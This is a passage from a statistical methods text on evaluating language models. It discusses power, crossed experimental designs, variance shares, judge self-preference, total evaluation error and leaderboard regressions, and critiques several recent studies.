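A study with low power also exaggerates the differences it detects. If the true difference equals one standard error, 1.28 points here, power is 17%. An estimate in the right direction must exceed 2.5 points to be significant, and such estimates average 3.2 points, two and a half times the true difference.

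When language models grade the answers, adding questions may not be enough to detect small improvements. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 grades that nine models gave to answers from dozens of systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28. Anand's formula uses 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to 50% power; for 80% power, the range is 0.83 to 1.77.

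Even with unlimited questions, Anand's figures would fall only to between 0.40 and 1.09, because each judge favours some systems over others and that preference affects every question. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which probably increased the disagreement. The limit applies to claims about judges in general, not to claims about scores from one named judge.

### Checking a method on real answers

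Simulated scores follow the equations that generated them, so a simulation that assumes independent questions and randomly varying repeats cannot show whether real data meet those assumptions. Real questions may share templates, and real repeats may not vary at random. Anand encountered the problem with repeats. At first, 99.8% of the repeated grades were identical copies because the service that connected to the models had stored its earlier responses and returned them. Anyone analyzing those data would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

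Evaluators can supplement simulations with real comparisons in which the true difference is known to be zero. Anand collected two more independent sets of answers from each of twelve systems, with the settings unchanged. Any significant difference between two sets from the same system is a false positive. These comparisons test whether the analysis correctly accounts for random variation in answers and grades, but not whether it accounts for the choice of questions, because the questions are the same in every set.

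An evaluator can check whether the planned test properly allows for variation between questions by randomly dividing the items of one bias category into two invented categories, running the test and repeating this many times. About 5% of the tests should be significant at the 5% level. If items share templates, all items from the same template must go into the same invented category, since splitting them up would hide the clustering. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan used the same idea, assigning invented laws to US states and testing the laws' "effect" on actual wage data. Passing these checks does not rule out confounding.

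## Controlled experiments that run several models under the same conditions

To find out why real scores differ, researchers set the conditions themselves and run several models under each one. In a crossed design, they run every model under every condition. Splitting items at random can show that a test has the right error rate, but it can't explain these differences.

Suppose an evaluator tests model A with a short prompt and gets 60%, then tests model B with a long prompt and gets 70%. The prompt is confounded with the model, so the gap could come from either or both. The evaluator can separate the two effects by running both models with both prompts. If A scores 60% with the short prompt and 64% with the long one, and B scores 66% and 70%, then the long prompt adds 4 points for each model, and B leads by 6 points with either prompt.

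The evaluator chose the prompt and kept everything else the same, so the 4 points are an effect of the prompt on these models. The 6 points are a difference between two products, and the experiment doesn't identify its cause because nobody assigned size, training data or default settings to A and B.

### Six models on 1,497 shared questions

Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models in a simple crossed design, with questions as the conditions. The study used 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, sampled proportionally from 14 subjects. Mandujano Reyes chose models with similar accuracy so that their ranking would not be obvious. Accuracy ranged from 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1 to 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

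Adding a term for each question raised F from 2.90 to 4.45. The models' mean square is the same in both ANOVAs, so the question terms reduced the residual mean square by about 35%. Five pairwise tests were significant with or without pairing, and correcting for 15 tests reduced that number to three.

Mandujano Reyes also reports a mistake in the first mixed model, which had a random intercept for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to the result of treating their scores as unrelated samples. The subject intercept added little because a subject's difficulty already cancels when models are compared on the same questions. Differences between questions within a subject stayed in the residual and inflated its variance. Adding an intercept for each question lowered the standard error to 1.30 points, almost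 the same as the 1.28 from the paired tests.

Only two of the three differences remained significant in the corrected mixed model. The third, a lead of 3.8 points for Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Yi-6B, had p = .0034, just above the cut-off of .05/15 = .0033. Both analyses are defensible, so whether this lead counts as significant depends on which one the analyst chooses.

### What a share of the variance depends on

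Many crossed experiments report how much of the variation in scores belongs to each factor. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-Bench*, had seven models write programs in 18 domain-specific languages, which are programming languages made for one field, such as Verilog for circuit design. They checked whether each program had valid syntax and whether it did what the task asked. An ANOVA on the 18 × 7 = 126 pass rates gave these values of eta-squared:

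| Source | Program does the task | Program has valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Model | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Residual, including the interaction | 15.2% | 19.5% |

The choice of model still matters, since the best model completed 18% of the tasks on average and the worst 5%. The models account for a small share of the variation because the languages differed even more, from 0% for three of them to 47% for GDScript, a language for writing games. The models also ranked differently from language to language. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings do not agree at all and 1 when they are identical, was 0.43.

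A different choice of languages would have changed these shares. Repeating the ANOVA on the published pass rates for only the six languages ranked third to eighth, with averages between 8% and 22%, gives 41% for model, 22% for language and 37% for the residual. This selection is deliberately narrow, but it puts model ahead of language. Zhou and colleagues tried milder restrictions, such as leaving out languages with fewer than 50 tasks, and language stayed far ahead, at 72% against 10% for model. They left out closed frontier models because of cost and reproducibility. Including a model that solved most of the tasks would have increased the model share.

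Models and languages are crossed, but each language has its own tasks and checker, so the design also confounds language with both. A Lean program has to pass a proof checker, while a LaTeX document has to pass checks on its structure. The 77% therefore includes differences in task difficulty and checker strictness.

One unusual condition can dominate the result. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until they were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format and so no longer measured the same thing. The decision was reasonable, but Messing had to make it before using the data to judge whether prompts matter.

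The choice of outcome also matters. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system scored the ideas for originality, and the researchers counted the ideas.

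| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompts mattered for originality because several were designed to raise it, for example by giving the model a creative persona. None asked for more ideas. If the prompts had been ten paraphrases of one plain instruction, they would probably have explained a much smaller share of the variance in originality too.

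In *AMEL*, differences between 12 models made up 2.6% of the variance and differences between items 6.6%. The outcome was how far a model's answers to an item change when other questions and answers come first. Subtracting each model's answers without that history removes its general tendency to say yes or no before the analysis, so these figures are not comparable with the 7.9% from *DSL-Bench*.

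### Effects that cancel in the average

*DEPART* analyses the scores of seven open-weight models on multilingual benchmarks. One of its predictors is tokenizer fertility, the average number of pieces into which a model's tokenizer splits a word. Fertility is high when the tokenizer handles a language badly. The estimated average effect of fertility on reasoning benchmark scores was close to zero.

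When the regression gave each model its own slope for fertility, the slopes had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points per one-standard-deviation change in fertility. Differences between the slopes accounted for 12.1% of the variance, about as much as differences between the models' average scores (12.7%). *DEPART* concludes that effects in different models had cancelled each other out.

With seven models and slopes that vary this much, the standard error of the average slope is at least 5.8/√7 = 2.2 points, so the data do not rule out an average effect of several points in either direction. *DEPART* also describes its analysis as observational. The researchers ran all the models through the same pipeline but could not assign fertility, which is related to a language's script and to how much text exists in that language.

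Averages over benchmarks hid differences in the same way:

| Source | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark × model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Language, after language features | 1.5% | 1.4% |

A model that did well on one understanding benchmark usually did well on the others. On reasoning benchmarks the interaction was far larger than the model effect, so a single reasoning score would not show which models are good at what. The 1.5% in the language row is only the variation left unexplained by the interactions and by features such as script and language family. Before the regression included those features, the standard deviation across languages was about 8 points.

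Averaging across conditions can also cancel out opposing effects. *AMEL* asked models for yes-or-no judgements on 63 items about code, online comments and meals. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly no, mostly yes or balanced. The average change scores were −11.3 points after mostly no, +5.3 after mostly yes and −10.1 after a balanced history. The headline result of −5.4 points is the average of these three scores, and would have been −3.0 without the balanced condition.

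The direction of the effect is uncertain because the formula in *AMEL* gives a positive score for a move towards the answers in the history, but *AMEL* interprets the negative average as conformity in its results section. Under either interpretation, Qwen3 4B shifted significantly in the opposite direction to most of the other models.

Missing and duplicated answers also disrupted the design. A crash left duplicate rows for Qwen3 30B, and the number of models with a significant effect is 10 or 11 depending on which duplicates the analysis keeps. The software that extracted yes or no from the answers failed on 7% of them, more often without a history (9.7%) than after mostly negative answers (6.3%). The overall d is −0.17, but it would be −0.03 or −0.32 under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing answers.

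### Language roles in multilingual tasks

A worker might give a model an instruction in Spanish about an English email and ask for a summary in Chinese. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, varied these three roles separately. They wrote 90 items and presented each in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese to 20 models, which gave 48,600 answers. Here the conditions are crossed with the items as well as the models, so differences in difficulty between items can't explain a difference between languages. An answer counted as a success if it had the right meaning, language and format. The OLS regression was:

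success = intercept + instruction language + content language + response language + model terms + item terms + residual

The coefficients, in percentage points compared with English, have standard errors clustered by item.

| Role | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +1.1 (−0.5 to 2.6) | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |
| Content | +2.9 (1.1 to 4.7) | +2.1 (−0.3 to 4.4) |
| Response | −10.8 (−14.7 to −7.0) | −11.3 (−15.3 to −7.3) |

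Zhan and colleagues correctly conclude from the regression that neither the mix of models nor the difficulty of the items explains the response effect. The design already guaranteed this, because adding model and item terms can't change a coefficient in a complete table. Models succeeded on 71.1% of Spanish responses and 81.9% of English ones, which gives the same difference of −10.8 points.

Clustering made a much bigger difference. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error for that coefficient would be about 0.9 points instead of 3.8. The wider interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of models, because the regression gives every model the same language effects.

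This limitation matters for one of the smaller results. Success was 69.4% when only the response language differed from the other two and 70.5% when all three differed. Resampling the items gave a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.2 points for the gap, so it is statistically significant for these 20 models. But 12 models did better when all three languages differed, 7 did worse and 1 did about the same. A sign test on the 19 models with a gap gives p = .36. Zhan and colleagues therefore conclude only that the number of mismatched languages does not predict difficulty, not that mixing three languages makes a task easier.

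The large effect of response language partly reflects the grading. Under the rules, a Spanish answer failed if it kept an English word such as "Room". In a subset of 1,800 answers, a more lenient rule raised success in Spanish from 55.0% to 63.7% but left Chinese almost unchanged at about 53%, compared with 90.3% for English. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the meaning of answers in two of the three task types. When GPT-4.1 replaced it, the gap between the best and worst response languages narrowed from 11.3 to 9.0 points. Both judges were among the 20 models tested, so a judge could have favoured its own answers.

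### When models judge one another

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, designed a regression to measure such favouritism. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then graded all 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people also rated every answer. Model identity therefore enters the data twice, as the author of an answer and as its judge:

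judge's score = intercept + judge term + judge's slope × human score + own-answer term + same-family term + quality term + residual

The judge term accounts for some judges being more lenient than others. The human score is included as a measure of the answer's actual quality, because a good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. The own-answer term is then the extra credit a judge gives its own answers compared with equally good answers by others.

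GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models, favoured their own answers, and judges from the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models in their family. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. The effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the bias.

The equation has no term for the author, the model that wrote the answer. Suppose that people rate A's and B's answers equally, at 0.90, but both models, acting as judges, give A's answers 0.95 and B's 0.90. The regression would show A favouring itself by 0.05 and B biased against itself by the same amount, even though the two judges agree completely and both rate A's style higher than people do. Author terms would account for this shared difference and leave the own-answer effect as an interaction between judge and author.

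One robustness check partly answers this objection. Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from judge models of an unrelated family, which would presumably share any preference common to language models. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves.

Errors in the human ratings are harder to rule out. If the ratings capture only half of a real quality difference, the other half remains in the own-answer term and makes a strong model look biased. The study acknowledges that noisy ratings can inflate its estimates. Its standard errors allow for unequal variances but not for clustering, even though nine judges scored each answer on several qualities. The 90% intervals are therefore probably too narrow. Even with correct intervals, nine tests at the 10% level would produce 0.9 false positives on average if no judge were biased.

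### Total evaluation error

Messing treats judges, prompts and items as parts of one measurement, and calls the resulting uncertainty total evaluation error. The name comes from survey research, where statisticians add up the errors from every stage of a survey. The approach starts from a mixed model:

score = overall mean + item + prompt version + temperature + judge + two-way interactions + cell error + repeat noise

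The cell error contains any higher-order interactions. Once a pilot study has estimated the variance of each part, the analyst can predict the precision of a larger study. For N items, P prompt versions, M judges and R repeats, leaving out the temperature terms:

variance of the average = V(item)/N + V(prompt)/P + V(judge)/M + V(item × prompt)/(N × P) + V(item × judge)/(N × M) + V(prompt × judge)/(P × M) + V(cell)/(N × P × M) + V(repeat)/(N × P × M × R)

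Adding items does not change the prompt, judge and prompt × judge terms, because they do not depend on N. The usual standard error omits these terms, so its confidence interval narrows around the result for one particular judge and prompt as items are added.

Suppose that single answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, and that the choice of judge and prompt shifts the whole average by a typical 2 points. An evaluator who uses one judge and one prompt gets these results:

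| Items | Reported 95% margin | Actual standard error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 5.4 | 93% |
| 400 | ±4.9 | 3.2 | 87% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | 2.3 | 66% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 2.1 | 37% |

More items improve the estimate, but the reported margin of error shrinks faster than the actual error. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. Three judges rated 4,676 pairs of answers under five prompt wordings. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% coverage with 2,000. Intervals that included the extra terms had coverage of 95% or above.

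The "true" value in this test was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. The ordinary interval is appropriate if the evaluator only wants to know how one specific judge with one fixed prompt would score similar answers, but few readers of a safety score want to know that.

Messing also analysed AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models' answers are safe. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models to 36 prompts.

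| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three terms that involve judges account for 73% of the variance. This share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, so no single judge was responsible for it. Judges rated 94% of answers safe, and the variance came mainly from borderline cases.

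These are shares of the variance of the average score, not of single ratings. Repeat noise is a large part of a single rating's variance but less than 0.5% of the average's. The shares depend on the design, so with ten times as many items, the item and item × judge terms would shrink to a tenth of their size and the judge share would rise to about 70%.

The judge term is hard to reconcile with treating judges as fixed. If the target is the average of these three judges, their differences add no uncertainty and the interval is too wide, as Messing's simulations confirm with coverage of 99% to 100%. If the target includes other judges, three are too few to estimate how much judges vary. When judge differences account for most of the uncertainty, the correct cut-off is closer to 4.3 standard errors than to the formula's 1.96. The interval is still more realistic than one that ignores differences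 between judges.

MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work. Later versions of the benchmark use a single trained evaluator, so the shares describe Messing's panel and not the current scoring.

Evaluation budgets are better spent on different judges than on repeats. For AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats would have reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

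The same method can change which models' intervals overlap on a leaderboard. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and its published intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing used results for 17 models under six harnesses to add the variation between tasks and the model × harness interaction, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With both included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

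Variation between judges and prompts also lets developers raise a score without improving the model. The highest score among 27 equally good entries is expected to be about two standard deviations above their average. Messing estimates that a developer who submitted 27 variants to an automated version of Chatbot Arena and published only the best would gain 56 rating points with one judge and one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32 points.

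### Effect sizes without p-values in pathology

A scanned tissue slide is too large for a language model to read at full resolution, so researchers cut it into patches. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the patches, their magnification, their number, and whether GPT-5 saw them together or judged each one separately, with a majority vote deciding the answer. In the first stage, they tested all 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations on 20 slides for each of five tasks.

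They ran an ANOVA for each task and reported omega-squared, but chose not to test for significance. Every combination used the same slides, and the majority votes for 10 and 20 patches reused answers from the runs with 30 patches. The results therefore had correlated errors, but the F-test assumes independent errors. A regression on individual answers with a term for each slide could have accounted for much of the correlation from using the same slides, but not for the reused answers.

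The problem still partly affects omega-squared, because its correction for noise uses the same residual mean square as the F-test. Shared errors can therefore make the correction too small. Weihrauch and colleagues used the omega-squared values only to rank the factors and decide what to test next. They carried forward only one finding from the first stage, the advantage of showing the patches together, because it was large and consistent across tasks.

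Over the full set of 934 questions, showing the patches together was better in every task, by 2 to 12.5 points. The study then compared 36 combinations of the other three factors. The best combination for each task raised accuracy from the usual method's 15.1% to 43.9% for cancer type, and from 38.1% to 71.6% for organ. The best of 36 scores on the same questions is likely to be partly luck, so the results for one compromise setting, 39.5% and 62.9%, are more reliable.

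The researchers also tested the compromise setting on 185 slides they had not used to choose it. It raised scores over those from small, highly magnified patches by 3.8 points for GPT-5, 7.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 23.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the standard error of GPT-5's gain is about 4 points, so the data are compatible with no gain. Gemini's gain is about five standard errors. Scores rose for all three models, but the gain for GPT-5, the only model that went through the full experiment, was a poor predictor of the gains for the other two.

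### Models and conditions outside the design

None of these studies drew its models at random, so none can show whether other models would respond in the same way. Four of the seven models in *DSL-Bench* belong to the Qwen family, and the 20 models in the language-role study come from seven developers. Mandujano Reyes picked six models because their scores were close, so that comparison is a good test of the statistics but doesn't show how much language models differ in general.

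These experiments also cover only some of the possible conditions. Haase and colleagues asked about one object, a plastic bottle. *AMEL* used no history shorter than five questions, so its results can't show whether one earlier answer is enough to shift a judgement. The pathology experiment did not vary how the images were preprocessed.

A factor that researchers hold constant has a variance share of zero, however important it is. The ANOVA in *DSL-Bench* used one basic prompting method throughout, so it has no row for prompts. When Zhou and colleagues later gave the models more detailed instructions and examples, the average pass rate rose by only 2.4 points, but it went up in 12 languages and down in 6. Of the 126 combinations of model and language, 65 improved, 38 got worse and 23 stayed the same.

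## Regressions across public models collected from leaderboards

An evaluator can choose a model's prompt but not its size, developer or release date. To study those properties, researchers collect published scores for hundreds or thousands of models and regress the scores on the properties. Most use the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The leaderboard's first version averaged scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, and its second version used harder benchmarks.

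The coefficients from such regressions are associations. Suppose that models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) score 10 points higher than models with 7 billion. Companies that can afford to train large models may also have better data and more experienced staff, which may explain part of the gap. A crossed experiment can't separate size from those advantages because each model has only one size.

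### What model terms absorb

Suppose that an evaluator has 1,000 right-or-wrong answers from each of 20 models and wants to know whether larger models score higher. One natural attempt is a regression on all 20,000 answers:

score = intercept + model terms + b × size + residual

This equation has no unique solution, for the following reasons:

1. Size has the same value in all 1,000 rows of a given model.
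2. The size column is therefore an exact weighted sum of the columns that identify the models.
3. Raising b by 1 and lowering each model's own level by its size leaves every prediction unchanged.
4. Every value of b therefore fits the data equally well.

Statistical software usually handles this by dropping a column. If it drops size, the output has no size coefficient. If it drops the last model's indicator, the output includes a size coefficient that looks valid but compares only the two models without an indicator. If those two score 50% and 59% and the second is eight times as large (three doublings), the estimated effect is 3 points per doubling, whatever the other 18 models scored. The standard error of about 0.7 makes this estimate look precise.

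Model terms absorb openness, developer, architecture and release date in the same way. This helps when the question is about prompts, because none of those properties can distort the answer. An interaction such as size × prompt can still be estimated, because the prompt varies within each model. But to estimate the effect of size itself, the analyst has to remove the model terms and compare models with one another.

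Each model then supplies one observation. Federiakin (2025) counts the sample size the same way in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, which applies methods from human testing to leaderboards and treats the models as test-takers.

### Twenty models from five families

Even 20 models may provide less evidence than 20 observations. Suppose that they come from five developers with four models each, and that two developers release their models openly and three do not. The open models score 5 points higher on average. Family averages have a standard deviation of 8 points, models within a family differ with a standard deviation of 6, and scores are near 50%. The variance of one family's average is:

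8² + 6²/4 + 50²/4,000 = 64 + 9 + 0.6 = 73.6

The standard error of the gap between two open and three closed families is √(73.6 × (1/2 + 1/3)) = 7.8 points. The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as independent:

| Independent unit | Number | Standard error | 95% margin | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20,000 | 0.7 | ±1.4 | < .001 |
| Models | 20 | 4.6 | ±9.7 | .29 |
| Families | 5 | 7.8 | ±24.9 | .57 |

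Only the last row is correct here, because openness is a choice each developer made once. Testing every model on a million items would lower that row's standard error only from 7.83 to 7.80.

The correlation between models in the same family is 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64, so the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.9. When estimating the effect of a property that whole families share, 20 such models give about as much information as 7 unrelated ones. Relatedness makes the estimate more precise when the property varies within families, as size does, because comparing a family's large model with its small one removes much of what they share.

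### How alike related models are

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured correlations within 12 groups of sibling models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The average correlation within a group ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71, compared with about 0.50 between models from different providers.

These figures measure how strongly two models' scores rise and fall together when the benchmark's questions change. A regression on size needs the correlation between the models' residuals instead, so an analyst can't use 0.71 directly in the design effect above.

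The correlation also depends on how the leaderboard calculates its score. For five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, against 14,042 in MMLU, so its score is noisier and contributed 91% of the variance of that average. When they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

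Leaderboard entries are also a selected group. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before one release and published the best. Yang and Chen calculate that choosing the best of 27 related variants requires as strict a significance threshold as choosing from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated the variants are. Their calculation applies to picking a winner, not to regression, but a developer's regression coefficient may still partly reflect how many variants it tried. Even without correcting for this selection, 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different providers were not significant.

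### Pairs of models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can resemble one another too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of which had ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and every pair agreed more often than that.

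Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract unrelated test-takers too. The regression is more informative, because it compares pairs of models with one another. Its outcome is the agreement rate of a pair, and its main coefficients, in percentage points, are:

| Predictor | Coefficient | t |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | 21 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | 102 |
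| Difference in size, per standard deviation | −2.2 | −52 |
| Accuracy of first model, per standard deviation | +1.4 | 32 |
| Accuracy of second model, per standard deviation | +1.3 | 30 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +2.3 | 66 |

Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 1.4 + 1.3 + 2.3 = 5.0 points more often than two average models. If one is above average and the other below by the same amount, they agree 2.2 points less often.

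Kim and colleagues conclude that models converge in their errors as they improve. The questions could also explain this pattern, because two accurate models are both wrong mainly on the hardest questions and on those with a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all models that give the right answer are marked as making the same error.

The t statistics are too large. The 349 models form 349 × 348 / 2 = 60,726 pairs, and each model belongs to 348 of them. A model with unusual habits affects all 348. The paper gives ordinary standard errors and describes no correction for this overlap. To see how much it can matter, write the agreement between models i and j as:

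agreement = average + uᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here u is a model's own tendency to agree with others and e is specific to the pair. With M models, the variance of the average agreement is:

variance = 4 × V(u) / M + V(e) / (number of pairs)

The correct standard error is 13 times the ordinary one if the two u terms account for half of the variation between pairs, and still 6 times if they account for only a tenth. Coefficients for accuracy, which is a property of single models, have the same problem.

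Coefficients for a shared company or architecture are less affected by this particular overlap, because each model's tendency to agree enters both its matched and its unmatched pairs and partly cancels. But all pairs of Llama-based models share whatever is peculiar to Llama, so the evidence on architecture also depends on how many architectures the data contain. With t = 102, the architecture coefficient would remain significant even if its standard error were 20 times larger. The company coefficient would barely remain significant if its standard error were 10 times larger. Among 20 models that rated job applicants, Kim and colleagues found no significant company effect even with ordinary standard errors (p = .09).

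Political scientists have the same difficulty with pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015) developed a standard error that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a member. An analyst can also shuffle the company labels among the 349 models many times, rerun the regression after each shuffle and count how often the coefficient is at least as large as 6.6. Each shuffle changes a model's label in all of its pairs at once, which preserves the correlation between pairs that share a model.

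### Variance shares for 4,000 leaderboard entries

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries from the second leaderboard. They warn of pseudoreplication, because many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. They fitted a mixed model to each entry's score on each benchmark, with random effects for benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type (such as chat model or merge), along with their interactions.

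| Source | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Interactions | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Residual | 15.0% | 11.3% |

The benchmark share is large because some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect the ranking of models evaluated on all six. Leaving it out of the first column raises the contributor share to 15% and the architecture share to 7%.

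A contributor's identity is therefore more informative about scores than architecture, but the reason is unclear. Hardy and colleagues treat the contributor label as a stand-in for unrecorded differences in training data, computing power and methods, not as a causal effect of the person or company. The architecture label is also coarse, since two networks with the same design can be trained very differently.

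The second column comes from a regression that also let the effect of size differ between contexts, such as benchmarks and contributors. The square of the average size effect was only 1.12 times the total variance of those differences, so the standard deviation of the effect was about 94% of its average. If the effects follow a normal distribution, larger models score lower in about one context in seven. The average effect therefore poorly predicts how extra size would change scores on a particular benchmark for a particular contributor.

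Hardy and colleagues then estimated a general ability underlying all six benchmarks. Its relation to model size looked far more stable, with a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the raw scores. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.97 comes from repeating the analysis on resampled sets of questions, so it can't show that the relation would hold in other model families. That regression also had a random effect for the contributor but none for the base model, so two contributors who fine-tuned the same Llama model count as independent evidence.

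### One factor at a time

An older study, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), shows the risks of analysing one property at a time. It covers 1,186 models taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024, with separate ANOVAs for training type, architecture and size range. Each ANOVA is followed by Tukey tests, which compare every pair of groups while limiting the chance of any false positive to 5%.

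The groups varied widely in size. Llama models made up 54% of the data and Mistral models 2.4%. Only 1.8% of the models, about 21, had received reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between RLHF models, instruction-tuned models and other fine-tuned models, and questioned whether instruction tuning has an advantage. With so few RLHF models, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups perform equally. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the Tukey interval for the difference in mean score between the 21 RLHF models and the 178 instruction-tuned models extends about 9.5 points either side of the estimate, even if all the models are independent.

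Sun and colleagues also fitted curves for size with a random effect for architecture, which partly addresses the confounding between factors. The separate ANOVAs don't, because each one attributes to its own factor any variation shared with the others. For example, if most Mistral models are recent and most GPT-2 models are old and small, the differences between architectures also reflect differences in date and size.

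### Type I, II and III sums of squares

The types of sums of squares differ in how they handle such overlap. The invented table below gives the average scores of 12 models.

| Release | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 (6 models) | 42 (2 models) | 2 |
| Newer | 50 (1 model) | 58 (3 models) | 8 |

Type I sums of squares add the factors one at a time and attribute to each only the variation it explains beyond the earlier ones.

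| Order | Size | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 302 | 375 |
| Release first | 36 | 641 |

Both rows add up to 677. The order determines which factor gets the 266 they share, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

Type II compares large and small models within each release period, then combines the two gaps according to how much information each contains. The older models contain twice as much information about size, so the combined gap is (2 × 2 + 8) / 3 = 4. Type III also includes the interaction and gives the two periods equal weight, so its gap is (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. With a residual mean square of 9 on 8 degrees of freedom, the tests for size are:

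| Type | Gap | Sum of squares | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, size first | 10.2 | 302 | 33.5 | < .001 |
| II | 4.0 | 36 | 4.0 | .08 |
| III | 5.0 | 50 | 5.6 | .046 |

All three types give the same result when every cell has the same number of models, but here they test different hypotheses. The 10.2 gap ignores release date, so it is a fair description of how these large and small models differ but a poor estimate of what size contributes. Type II suits an analysis that assumes the gap is the same in both periods. Type III doesn't assume this, but it tests an average of the two gaps, 2 and 8, that may describe neither period well. A paper should name the type it used, because software defaults differ, and should report each period's gap when the gaps differ this much.

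### Size, release date and architecture

The same overlap affects regressions with continuous predictors, where statisticians call it collinearity. With n models and a correlation r between size and release date, the standard error of the size coefficient is approximately:

SE = residual SD / [SD of size × √(n × (1 − r²))]

If r is 0.9, then 1 − r² is 0.19, and 20 models provide roughly as much information about size as four models would if size and date were unrelated. Removing date from the regression reduces the standard error, but the size coefficient then includes the effect of date. In the table of 12 models, removing date changes the gap from 4.0 points to 10.2.

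More useful data come from models that break the pattern, such as recent small ones. For example, *From Parameters to Performance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that matching GPT-3.5 took an open model with 70 billion parameters in July 2023 (LLaMA 2), but only 9 billion by May 2024 (Yi-1.5). Models of different sizes that a developer releases on the same day are also useful, because release date can't explain the differences among them.

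Wang and colleagues collected the design details of about 160,000 open models, of which about 6,000 had scores on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They predicted the scores with several methods. Linear regression was much less accurate than a random forest, which averages many decision trees that split the models at thresholds such as 32 layers.

| Benchmark | Linear regression R² | Nearest neighbours R² | Random forest R² |
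|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54% | 77% | 81% |
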